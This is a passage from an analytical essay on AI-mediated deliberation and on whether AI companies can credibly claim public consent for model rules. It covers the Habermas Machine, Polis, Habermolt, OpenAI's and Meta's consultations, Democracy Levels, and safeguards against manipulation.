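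Discussion through the machine also left groups less divided. The researchers measured this by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's, so an 80–20 split scores 60 and an even split scores 0. The score rose after people used the machine, but not after they only read one another's opinions. Support for the majority's position grew, even though the revised statements gave the minority's views more weight than its share of the group. Perhaps the concessions made the majority's position more reasonable, or perhaps people accept a position more readily when they see their objection acknowledged. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

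### Must a discussion end in agreement?

In a 2025 philosophical critique, *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can help people deliberate, but argues that a machine for generating consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement, moral inclusivity and the kind of rationality it assumes.

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the process can't end in disagreement. If a group discovers that its members' positions are irreconcilable, the machine has failed, even though the members may have learned something important. Tessler and colleagues named the machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas because he held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Palomo Hernández thinks they misread Habermas, and that he wants people to enter a discussion open to agreement but considers consensus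 unattainable and every decision open to challenge.

Palomo Hernández also objects that participants never argue with one another. Each writes alone, and the Habermas Machine treats what they write as fixed preferences to satisfy. Participants did change their minds, but without having to defend a view to someone who rejected it. A privacy campaigner and a man who was once wrongly arrested might improve each other's arguments if they met. Instead, each only reads a statement that the model predicts they will both like.

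Another objection is that participants didn't set the agenda. A language model generated the questions from examples the researchers had written, and the researchers removed any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández concedes that the machine doesn't require this, because participants could choose the questions themselves.

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) address several of these worries. They presented the paper in April 2025, before either critique appeared, and don't respond to either author by name. They write that common ground can include an accurate account of a disagreement, such as "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". People on both sides could endorse that sentence. They also say that the machine should produce proposals for people to accept or reject, not binding policies. If a sponsor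 follows this advice, a failure to agree can be a legitimate result. Participants still don't argue with each other, though, and the researchers accept that private mediation may build less trust and empathy than meeting face to face.

The researchers acknowledge that the machine's design assumes people are sincere. Someone who misrepresents her opinion could skew the statement, and people who use the machine repeatedly may learn how. Because the machine combines rankings, claiming to hate a draft can at most make the reward model rank it last for her, which gives her no extra weight. But she can still write an opinion that leads the reward model to rank the strongest rival to her preferred draft last, a trick that also works against a Borda count. The researchers call for more work on detecting and discouraging such behaviour.

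They also admit that seeking endorsement from very large groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance", and suggest working in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table, then merge the statements ten at a time until one remained. People could inspect the result at every stage.

This would make the process easier to check, but the sponsor could steer it through the seating plan. Suppose 100 of the thousand residents have at some time been suspected because of a misunderstanding. If each sits at a different table, they make up only one in ten people at every table, and their concern may be left out of all 100 first-round statements. If they sit together, they fill ten tables, and that concern will probably come first in ten statements. Random seating makes it hard to favour either side,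 but it usually spreads a small group across many tables.

### Agreement across groups

Polis, the voting platform that Anthropic used for Collective Constitutional AI, takes a different approach. It sorts participants into groups according to how they vote, then scores each statement by multiplying together the rates at which the groups agree with it:

score = ∏₉ (*A*₉ / *N*₉)

Here *N*₉ is the number of people in group *g* who voted on the statement and *A*₉ is the number who agreed. The formula leaves out smoothing, a small correction in which Polis adds one to the number who agreed and two to the number who voted. This stops a statement with a single favourable vote from getting a perfect score and hardly matters in large groups.

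Multiplying the groups' support rates prevents a large group from outvoting a small one. Suppose 85% of one group and 40% of another support the draft that would have the assistant report only threats to life. The score is 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.34, however large the first group is. If the first group had 900 members and the second had 100, a simple count would give 80.5% support, even though most of the second group did not support the draft.

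However, the formula doesn't penalise vagueness. If 90% of each group agrees that the assistant should balance privacy against safety, that statement scores 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, more than twice the score of the statement that would settle the question. A sponsor that published the top five statements might publish five vague ones.

A few fake participants can also raise the score if they join a small group, because small and large groups count equally. If the second group has 100 members and 40 agree, adding 50 fake supporters raises agreement to 90 out of 150, or 60%. The score of the specific statement then rises from 0.34 to 0.85 × 0.60 = 0.51. In a group of 1,000, the same rise would take 500 fake supporters.

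The fake participants first have to get into the right group by voting as its members do on other statements. If they vote so differently that Polis puts them in a group of their own, and all of them support the statement, the score becomes 0.85 × 0.40 × 1 = 0.34, which gains them nothing. But a separate group works well for blocking a statement. If 50 fake participants form their own group and only 10% of them support the vague statement, its score falls from 0.81 to 0.081. The rule that keeps a real minority from being ignored also allows a fake minority to block any statement.

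### Habermolt

On Habermolt, the public platform run by Low and colleagues, AI agents write the opinions as well as the statements. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes about them. It can then join a discussion on its own if it judges that it has enough information, or interview the user on the topic first. By the time of the 2026 study, the platform had hosted 140 discussions with 2,404 opinions.

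Agents acting alone wrote opinions that were unusually alike. Low and colleagues measured this with software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. Opinions in the same discussion had an average similarity of 0.745 when agents relied on their notes, and 0.649 after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions from agents acting alone began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, probably on a wider range of models, averaged 0.747.

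Only 33 of the opinions followed a topic interview, compared with 766 from agents acting alone, and the people interviewed may already have had more distinctive views. Still, the pattern suggests that agents fill gaps in their notes with the model's default answers. If the hypothetical company let such agents discuss crime reporting, it might find broad agreement among its users because most of the opinions came from similar models.

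The platform then turns these opinions into one statement. Agents propose statements and rank them, and the platform picks the winner using the Schulze method, a rule based on head-to-head comparisons. Low and colleagues compared this with nine other ways of combining the same opinions in ten discussions. Two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, estimated how often an agent would find each resulting statement more representative than a plain summary by one model. They also rated how easily someone could act on it, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy.

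| Method | More representative than plain summary: GPT judge | Claude judge | Ease of acting on it: GPT judge | Claude judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank statements (Habermolt) | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Same rankings, counted another way | 57% | 88% | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Plain summary by one model | 50% | 50% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| One model told to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| One model told to take the strongest position | 42% | 71% | 1.7 | 1.1 |
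| Model writes varied proposals, agents rank them | 24% | 36% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Model writes minority positions, agents rank them | 14% | 23% | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Each statement tied to one agent's opinion, agents rank them | 20% | 37% | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Same statements, judge picks most acceptable of top three | 23% | 42% | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Same statements, most disagreeable wins | 13% | 11% | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Low and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between statements agents recognise as theirs and statements that are usable. Habermolt's own method produced the statements that agents would most readily recognise, but these gave only a general direction. Telling one model to be specific produced the most usable statements, but Low and colleagues say that agents didn't recognise those.

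The evidence for the second half of this conclusion depends on the judge. According to GPT, 26% of agents would find the specific statement more representative than the plain summary, but according to Claude, 87% would. If Claude is right, a sponsor can have a much more specific statement with little loss of representativeness. The company would need to ask real people to find out which judge was right, because neither judge's figure came from actual votes. Most of the other methods did poorly on both measures, so a vague statement isn't necessarily a popular one.

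When someone proposes a new statement on Habermolt, the agents haven't read it yet, so the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking until they next update theirs. This can decide a close contest, even though it seems neutral. Suppose 50 agents rank two privacy statements above two safety statements, and 50 others do the reverse. A new statement goes into the middle of all 100 rankings, so it ties 50–50 with each of the other four. If its author joins as the 101st agent and ranks it first, it beats every rival by 51 to 50. The platform would then name it as the consensus, although only its author had considered it.

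Users could correct such errors, but only 8 of 91 had ever revised an opinion, even though the platform sends each user a weekly email about the action most likely to misrepresent them. When a user corrects her agent's notes, the agent uses them in later discussions but doesn't fix opinions it has already submitted elsewhere. The company therefore can't treat an unedited opinion as one that the user has approved.

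### Agreement that comes too easily

Before their budget experiment, Anthis and colleagues let agents write rules in words. They ran 1,000 discussions about how swarms of AI agents should behave, and each group produced three to ten short rules. The agents represented 368 simulated people. Every discussion ended at the earliest round the procedure allowed, because the agents had already agreed.

The researchers then asked each simulated person to rate from 1 to 5 how well the rules represented their view. The simulated people gave their own group's rules an average of 4.65 and those of a group they had no part in 3.97. They found the rule they most wanted in 90% of their own groups' policies and in 69% of the others. Taking part therefore made a difference, but not a large one. Measured from the lowest possible score of 1, satisfaction with the other group's rules was about four fifths as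 high as satisfaction with their own.

One reason is that the policies had so much in common. Of the 1,000 policies, 916 required human approval for some kinds of action, but only 35 protected an agent that reported a problem and 10 penalised deliberately false reports or sabotage. People may really agree about human approval, but the raters were language models playing people and may be easier to please than the people they represent. If the hypothetical company announced an average rating of 4.65, it would sound like strong evidence for the discussion. A reader would need the 3.97 to see how little of that rating depended on who took part.

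Discussion can also make agreement easier by removing the facts that people would disagree about. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) broke 710 moral dilemmas and 1,044 news stories into short factual statements and marked those that could change someone's judgment. They gave each agent some of the facts and a position for or against, then let the agents talk for three rounds. They counted a fact as lost if no agent mentioned it in the final round.

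Groups lost between 22% and 72% of the important facts, depending on the model, the type of case and which agents could talk to each other. Some of this loss is harmless, because an agent may leave out a fact that someone has already said, and Wan and colleagues accept that any discussion has to compress information. But the loss was much greater when agents talked to one another. On the news stories, GPT-4.1 lost 19% of the important facts over three rounds without interaction and 68% when every agent could read every other. The surviving facts also tended to be more abstract.

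Meanwhile, the agents' positions converged. In 59 to 76% of cases, the final majority gave the same yes-or-no answer that the underlying model gave when asked directly. Chance would produce a match about half the time, so the model's leaning explains only part of the agreement.

Telling agents to be stubborn kept them disagreeing for longer but hardly helped them keep the facts. Using models from different companies helped more. On the news stories, these mixed groups kept 60% of the important facts, compared with 36% for groups that mixed versions of GPT. A sponsor therefore can't use how long its proxies argued to judge whether they considered the evidence.

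The loss of facts during a discussion also makes it easier to manipulate. Wan and colleagues gave one agent in each group a piece of misinformation about a news story, and 59% of the groups' final outputs included it. GPT-4.1 had identified all of these falsehoods when it could read the whole story. In a discussion about an AI assistant reporting suspected crimes, the agents might leave out how often the assistant mistakes a novelist's research for a murder plot, while repeating an invented case in which a report saved a life.

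### When broad wording is an honest compromise

People can have good reasons to agree on something broad. They may share a principle but lack the information to apply it, or trust someone else to work out the details. A law that requires "reasonable care" is vague, but it still prohibits a lot of behaviour, and courts can settle the hard cases one at a time. Insisting on detail can also take too long. Tessler and colleagues describe how doctors, patients and others in the United States took 20 years to agree on a new ten-factor formula for allocating donated kidneys. A company whose assistant is already talking to people in danger may reasonably settle for a broad rule first.

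Broad wording can hide a decision, as its critics argue. If everyone endorses "balance privacy and safety" and the company then chooses option C, the people who wanted A have lost without a chance to object to C. An honest compromise would at least rule out some of the options. "Report only when a life is in danger, and let staff decide what counts as danger" leaves a lot open, but it excludes both A and C and specifies who will decide the rest.

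The company can test whether a statement means the same thing to the people who endorse it. Suppose 90 of 100 participants endorse the balancing statement. The company shows those 90 a conversation in which a user threatens a former partner, and asks what the statement requires. If 48 say that the assistant must report the user and 42 say that it must not, they agree on the wording but not on what it requires. If 85 give the same answer here and participants disagree only about the novelist, the statement is broad but still has content. People on both sides should choose the test conversations, since a sponsor could make a vague statement look clear by choosing easy ones.

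Another useful check is to compare ratings across groups, as Anthis and colleagues did. If people rate a statement from strangers almost as highly as their own, either the whole population agrees or the statement is too vague for anyone to dislike. Asking them about a more specific version helps distinguish the two, because support should fall sharply if it depended on vagueness but not if people really agree.

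A statement from a divided group should also say what the group is divided about. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes adding a line that names the conflicts a discussion hasn't resolved. The proposal, which Zaghouani hasn't yet tested, would also stop endorsement from being the only target. It would choose the statement with the highest value of

α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

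Coverage measures how well the text reflects each cluster of opinions, diversity does the same for minority clusters, and erasure measures how much of the most important criticisms the text leaves out. The sponsor could also steer the result through the weights α, β, γ and δ, so Zaghouani suggests that facilitators and participants' representatives agree on limits for them before the discussion starts. The scores also depend on similarity of meaning, which a model could exploit. For example, the sentence "Some people fear wrongful reports, but these fears are exaggerated" is close in meaning to the criticism it dismisses, so it might score well on erasure.

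To find out whether people compromised or merely gave in, the company can ask them privately what they gave up and what they got for it. A privacy campaigner might say that she agreed to the reporting of threats to life because the other side agreed to a check by staff. If she says only that everyone else had already agreed, or that she was tired of being asked, the company should record her as an objector.

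## Claiming public consent for the result

Suppose the hypothetical company has measured agreement carefully and found that most participants accept option B, under which its assistant reports a user only when a life is in danger. The company could announce that it listened to the public, that the public shaped the rule, or that the public consented to it. Each claim needs different evidence, and a company can easily have evidence for one and announce another.

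To show that it heard people, the company needs a record of what they said, a summary they recognise as their own views, and proof that the decision-makers received this while they could still change their minds.

To show that people changed the rule, a company also has to show what it would have done without them. The best evidence is a dated draft. If the draft already contained option B, the participants confirmed the rule but didn't change it. But a company can stage a change by drafting a rule it never meant to keep, such as one to report shoplifters, and then crediting the public with its removal.

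Consent requires people to know what they are agreeing to, say yes themselves, and be able to say no with some effect. If 800 of 1,000 participants accept option B, the other 200 haven't consented, and neither has anyone the company didn't ask. Democracies rely on a weaker form of consent, which political scientists call losers' consent, where people who lose a vote accept the result because they accept how it was reached. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) reports that its participants wanted a trail of evidence, credible oversight and a way to question the outcome before they would trust an AI-assisted process in civic life. They compared the process with local elections, which have public counts, identifiable officials and press scrutiny.

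### Why a proxy's yes is not consent

A proxy's yes is only a prediction, so Dworkin's objection to hypothetical contracts applies to it, however accurate the prediction is.

Existing predictions are also much more accurate for crowds than for individuals. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had about 1,000 people rate and write criteria for good chatbot answers, then used the criteria to score new answers. Of two answers, the one with the higher score was the crowd's favourite about 75% of the time, but an individual's favourite only a little over 60% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The accuracy for individuals is lower partly because people disagree, so no single score could match them all. Because of that disagreement, a company can't treat the crowd's preference as the consent of each person in it.

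People may also change their minds while an AI agent is speaking for them. In Anthis and colleagues' study, participants divided a budget before and after an agent represented them in a discussion, and their answers moved by an average of 13.9 percentage points. Some of this may be ordinary inconsistency, which can't be separated out because no group answered twice without a discussion in between. Still, an agent that relies on an earlier interview may accept a deal that the person it represents would now reject. Participants were also more satisfied when they spoke for themselves. How accurately they thought the agent had represented them explained almost none of the difference, so making agents more accurate may not be enough to satisfy people.

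People can consent through a representative, as they do when they give someone power of attorney. But the consent comes from the person who chose the representative, knew what the representative could agree to, and could dismiss them. A participant could authorise an AI agent in the same way, but giving an interview isn't enough to do so. When the company simulates a man from a few demographic labels, no real person has authorised the simulation to consent for them.

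### Participation-washing and the ladder

Participation-washing means using a show of public input to make a decision look legitimate when the input had little power over it. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* that AI developers could repeat this pattern from other fields. International development agencies have used participation to overcome local resistance to their schemes. Some cities require workshops with residents before approving a building project, but the experts who run them sometimes ignore what the residents say.

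Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, consultation and justice. People participate as workers when their photographs, clicks or writing help train a model, often without their knowledge or any payment. Consultation means asking people for their views in a short project. Participation as justice requires a long-term partnership that benefits both sides, and Sloane and colleagues doubt that this is compatible with making products for profit.

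A company that simulates an agreement without any participants and claims public consent is presenting its own work as consultation. The model can imitate nurses because nurses wrote things online for other reasons, and the company then announces what nurses would accept. People who attend a sham workshop can at least tell a journalist that nobody listened, but these nurses can't object because they don't know the simulation happened.

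In 1969, Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on involving residents in urban programmes, described a "ladder of citizen participation". Its two lowest rungs are manipulation and therapy, in which officials try to educate or cure the participants. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism because people may speak but can't make anyone act on what they say. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

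The two schemes can rate the same process differently, although *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) treats them as similar. Arnstein's ladder concerns power over the decision, while Sloane and colleagues also consider how long the relationship lasts and what participants get from it. If the company pays 1,000 people well for their advice but keeps the final say, it has treated them fairly as workers, but the process is still in the middle of Arnstein's ladder. A single binding vote would be near the top, even if the company never spoke to the voters again.

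### OpenAI's exercises

In May 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public decide how AI should behave. Each team had to involve at least 500 people and could choose from OpenAI's list of questions or write its own. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) named participation-washing as a danger. It also said that the results would not be binding, at least for now, and that finding better methods mattered more than the answers.

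By that standard, the grants were useful. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many teams found public opinion changed often, sometimes from day to day, and some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. One team produced guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that more than 72% of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported. OpenAI announced a new team to build on this work but did not announce any change to the rules for its models.

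A more ambitious exercise followed in August 2025, on the Model Spec, OpenAI's document setting out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, all of them able to read English. Each ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts chosen by OpenAI and explained the rankings, but they didn't review the Spec itself. A language model then ranked the same responses by applying the Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) concludes that people "largely agree with the Spec".

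Claiming public consent goes further than the evidence, because the participants agreed with a model's rankings of some examples, not with a document. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on data about human preferences, so it might have agreed with people whatever the Spec said. Running the model again without the Spec would show how much of the 80% agreement the Spec explains.

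OpenAI turned the largest disagreements into proposals and reviewed them internally. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), it clarified that models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, because someone could use this to target voters on a large scale. It postponed a decision on erotica for adults, which participants had supported, until it had done more research and product work. OpenAI published its reasons for these decisions along with the participants' data, and admitted that it hadn't checked its final proposals with the participants. It can therefore say that it heard them and that they prompted a small change, but not that they consented to the Spec.

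The erotica proposal also shows how hard it can be to tell whether public input changed anything. In October 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT would allow erotic content after all. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended this by saying the company is "not the elected moral police of the world". By March 2026 OpenAI was retreating from the idea after technical problems in testing and a shift towards business customers, according to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026). OpenAI had postponed, announced and backed away from the same policy within about seven months, while the participants' recorded preferences stayed the same. If OpenAI had launched the feature, it could have truthfully said that participants wanted it, even if their preferences had not influenced the decision.

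Altman's remark also works against the company. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) points out that nobody elected Altman to decide how much harm the world should accept in exchange for AI's benefits.

In January 2026 OpenAI released the criteria that participants had rated and written in the 2025 exercise. Hitzig and colleagues describe the criteria as the participants' views, not OpenAI's, and offer them as a way to compare models with what people want. They don't commit the company to following the criteria. They also warn that a shortened version, with up to four compatible criteria per prompt, often reflects the dominant views among participants.

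OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change and that staff from several departments approve the final version. It credits public feedback with many past changes. Readers could check that claim if OpenAI published each change beside the comments that prompted it.

### Meta, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In November 2025, Meta, Microsoft and four other companies worked with Stanford researchers to hold a public forum on AI agents. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, received briefings, questioned experts and talked in small groups. According to *People Shaping AI*, by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, outside academics and civil society groups vetted the briefings for balance and accuracy, which made it harder for the companies to slant them. Meta says it designs and runs its forums with the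 Stanford lab.

Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated in March 2026, reports that participants were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but less so if the user had to approve the final action. It doesn't name anything that Meta changed or refused to change because of these findings, though Meta promises to report from time to time on how its forums affect its decisions. Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer at Cohere, another company in the forum, said that the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". This may be true, but it suggests that the forum confirmed Cohere's plans rather than changed them.

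After its experiment with Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors and thanks colleagues and external reviewers for feedback. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* objects that the document leaves the decisions to Anthropic, and that its thoroughness makes questions look settled when the public should still be debating them. This is a different fault from participation-washing, because a company that openly says it decides isn't claiming anyone's consent. The word "constitution" may still suggest more public authority than a company's document has.

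The budget study at Google DeepMind, published in November 2026, was research, not policymaking. The researchers chose the topics, and no rule depended on what the 746 participants decided. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input, not replace it.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that AI developers have explored democratic methods but don't seem to have meaningfully adopted them. That fairly describes who holds power, but public input has had some effect. Anthropic added a principle on disability rights after its experiment, and OpenAI clarified its rule on political content.

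### How much power changes hands

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for describing such cases, which they call the Democracy Levels. It measures how much of a decision an organisation has handed over to a democratic process. For the hypothetical company's rule, the levels would look like this:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| L0 | The company writes the rule alone. |
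| L1 | Participants recommend option B, and the company does what it likes with the advice. |
| L2 | Participants write a complete rule. It takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it by a method fixed in advance. |
| L3 | The participants' rule takes effect, and the company can't veto it if it is feasible. |
| L4 | A binding process starts automatically in certain conditions, for example whenever the assistant gains a new way to contact the police. |
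| L5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes. |

Ovadya and colleagues put both Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI experiment and Meta's forums on AI at L1. Anthropic's experiment could have reached L2 if the company had fixed in advance how it would edit the public's principles and decide which to accept. OpenAI's 2025 exercise also fits the description of L1.

A simulated agreement without real participants would stay at L0, even if the company promised to obey the result, because Ovadya and colleagues define a democratic process by a kind of equality among its participants. Such a promise would give power to a model and to whoever configured it.

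A high level doesn't make a process fair or representative. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content, operates at L4 when it rules on individual posts, but Meta didn't design it to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore add questions about the quality of a process, including its robustness. They ask how vulnerable it is to strategic behaviour and manipulation, and whether it can cope with problems such as low turnout. They also ask about false claims of manipulation, which a losing side could use to discredit an honest result. Assessors answer these questions in writing, with no pass mark, so the answers are only as reliable as the people who give them.

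Robustness matters more as participants gain power. If fake participants swing a vote at L1, the company can ignore the result, but at L3 the result becomes the rule. Ovadya and colleagues warn that organisations that hand over power too early may bind themselves to bad decisions. But keeping a veto does not stop the company itself from manipulating the process. Even at L3, the company can choose when to consult people and what to ask. It could hold a binding vote on the wording of a warning message and ask only for advice on whether to call the police. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both AI developers and national governments, which would take this choice away from companies.

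### When a company may refuse

Non-binding advice can improve a rule, because a company can act on a good objection without giving anyone a vote. The company may also know things that participants don't. OpenAI's participants compared possible responses to one prompt at a time, and a political message tailored to one reader may look harmless. OpenAI had to consider what would happen if somebody generated millions of such messages.

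That is a good reason to refuse, but also to explain the danger to participants and ask them again. If they still wanted tailored messages, OpenAI could refuse because it disagreed with them, but it could no longer say that they hadn't considered the risk.

Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for a company to share power over a decision is stronger when the decision substantially affects outsiders who can't easily opt out. The rule on reporting crimes can affect such people, because someone who has never used the assistant can come under suspicion through a neighbour's conversation with it.

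### Telling advice from laundering

An honest company can commit to how it will use the results before seeing them. For example, it could promise to adopt option B if 60% of participants accept it, unless its assistant raises more than a stated number of false alarms. The company could then reject the result only for a reason it had given in advance.

It should also publish every proposal it refuses, with the reason, so that outsiders can check whether it applied the same reasoning to proposals it liked. To claim consent, it must let real people reject the final text, and their rejection must stop the rule from taking effect. OpenAI published refusals in 2025, but its participants could not block the final text.

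A sponsor's record of unwelcome results is also revealing. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the public would accept option B. The company's procedure announces acceptance 90% of the time when the public would accept B, and 80% of the time when it wouldn't. Hearing the announcement should raise the reader's estimate only to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

If the procedure wrongly announced acceptance only 20% of the time, the estimate would rise to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. A procedure that has never gone against its sponsor may be of the first kind, although the sponsor may also have been right about the public. One unwelcome result doesn't prove much either, because a company can lose a vote on something trivial without much harm. Better evidence would be that the company followed a result and lost money or users by doing so.

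An honest announcement from the company might be modest. It could say that 640 of 1,000 participants accepted option B, which the company had already drafted, and that they persuaded it to have staff check each report. It could add that most of them wanted the assistant to warn users first, but the company refused because a warning could endanger a victim. It could also say that nobody outside the group has agreed to anything.

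## Designing a procedure that is harder to manipulate

To make its result believable, the hypothetical company has to give up some of the freedom that would let it cheat. It can do this at each of the six steps, but every safeguard has a drawback and some interfere with others.

### The question: a panel and a register

An independent panel can write the question, choose the options, decide who counts as affected and set the fallback. Privacy groups, victims' groups and defence lawyers might each nominate members. The panel takes months and needs to see confidential figures, such as the assistant's false-alarm rate. The company can still bias the panel by choosing who nominates its members, so the company should publish the options the panel rejected and the reasons.

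The panel then registers the design by depositing a dated copy with an outside body before anyone runs the simulation. Medical researchers register clinical trials so they can't quietly change what counts as success. The company's registered design would list the configurations, the number of runs, the grounds for removing a response, the aggregation rule and the decision rule. The decision rule might be to adopt option B if at least 60% of a final sample accept it, and otherwise leave the assistant as it is.

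Registration protects simulations less well than drug trials. A drug trial is slow and hard to hide, but the company can quickly test hundreds of configurations in private and register the one it likes. A public lottery can prevent this. The panel lists all the configurations it considers defensible, and someone draws one after registration closes. If option C wins in 20% of them, the company has a 20% chance of getting C, however many it has tried in secret. Running the whole list and publishing every result is better still, if the company can afford it.

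### The proxies: several models and a right of correction

The company should run the simulation with several models and publish each result separately, because an average would hide differences between models like those Jang and colleagues found. Agreement among models is still weak evidence, since all six models in their study got the reactor question wrong.

Participants should also be able to inspect and correct their proxies. Few people will read a page of persona text, just as few Habermolt users ever revised an opinion. A specific question may work better: "Your proxy would accept option B if staff checked each report. Is that right?" The company would count a proxy only after its participant had answered. Some people will drop out rather than answer. Others will use the correction to exaggerate, so the company should keep both the original and corrected versions. A proxy built from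 demographic labels alone has no participant who can check it, so the company should leave it out of the count.

### The input: lotteries and credentials

Random selection is the best defence against organised groups. If a lobby has 10,000 members in a country of 50 million adults, all of them can answer an open call, but a random sample of 1,000 adults would include an average of 0.2 of them. Refusals weaken this protection. If every lobby member accepts the invitation but only 5% of other people do, a sample of 1,000 participants would include about four lobby members, which is still too few to matter unless the vote is very close.

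A lottery needs a list to draw from, such as a register of addresses, and a company with users in a hundred countries doesn't have one. A lottery may also miss small groups, such as people the police have wrongly suspected. To hear from enough of them, the panel would have to recruit extra people from the group, then give each less weight in the overall count.

If the company has to use an open call, personhood credentials can limit each person to one response. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) sets two requirements. First, an issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one credential. Second, the holder can prove to a website that she has a credential without revealing which one. The website knows her only by a pseudonym she uses nowhere else. It can therefore refuse a second response from her, but can't link her answers to her other accounts, even if it shares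 records with the issuer. The credential could also show that an AI agent acts for a real person, and that two agents act for the same person.

Several systems for proving that someone is a unique person already exist. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, photographs people's irises with a device called the Orb. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) reports that Zoom's business customers can now use World to show that they aren't deepfakes. According to Proof of Talk, World counted nearly 18 million verified people in April 2026, but nobody has audited the figure. Proof of Talk also reports that, of the three approaches it reviewed, only scanning bodies has drawn sustained action from regulators. Humanity Protocol, which scans palms, says it has issued more than eight million IDs. Biometric Update reports that Humanity Protocol has since moved away from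 proving only that someone is a unique person, and now aims to confirm details such as age and residency.

Another approach relies on people who have met vouching for one another. This needs no biometric scans, and a supporter quoted by Biometric Update warns that a global biometric database would be nearly impossible to protect from subversion. However, conspirators could vouch for people who don't exist. LF Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action* describes a demonstration and early talks about a version for Linux kernel contributors. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) works toward a more rigorous foundation that would also let people prove attributes such as an institutional affiliation. A defence lawyer, for example, could then prove her profession without giving her name.

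Any of these systems would exclude some people. Adler and colleagues note that about 850 million people have no official identity document. They add that people may speak less freely if they fear that someone will trace their words, even when nobody can. They also warn that issuers could gain a lot of power. If OpenAI ran a consultation and accepted only World's credentials, a business that OpenAI's chief executive helped found would decide who may take part.

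Credentials can't show who wrote an answer. A campaign could pay 500 people $20 each to lend their credentials, for a total of $10,000. If the company accepts credentials from five issuers that don't compare lists, one person might respond five times. A lobby's 10,000 real members can each get a credential honestly, so only random selection limits how many of them respond.

### Paying for the truth

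Neither a lottery nor a credential stops people from exaggerating. A strategyproof rule such as the median helps if the answers lie on a scale. For multiple-choice questions, Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Participants give their own answer and estimate what share of the others will give each answer. Each answer then earns

score = log (actual share / average predicted share)

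using the geometric mean as the average. If 30% of participants choose option A and the average prediction was 15%, everyone who chose A scores log 2, or about 0.69. Participants earn a separate score for accurate predictions.

The method rewards answers that are more common than people expect, and it works because people treat their own opinion as a clue to everyone else's. A woman who favours A might guess that 40% of people favour it, while people who reject A guess 20%. She expects the average prediction to fall between those figures, so she expects A to be more common than predicted. Someone who rejects A likewise expects his own answer to be more common than predicted. Each therefore expects to earn the most by answering honestly, as long as the others do too.

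Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested this by asking 133 people which names and terms they recognised. A third of the items didn't exist. Participants with no incentive claimed to recognise 20% of the invented items. Offering ten cents for every item recognised raised this to 42%, but adding truth payments to that offer brought it down to 14%. In a later experiment, participants received truth payments with no explanation and claimed fewer invented items as they went along.

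Weaver and Prelec deliberately set payments so that honesty earned more than lying. Claiming to know everything would have earned a typical participant an extra $4.17, while the expected reward for honesty was $8.33. Results with similar methods are mixed. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) describes an experiment in which people were honest more often for a fixed fee than for payments that depended on other people's answers.

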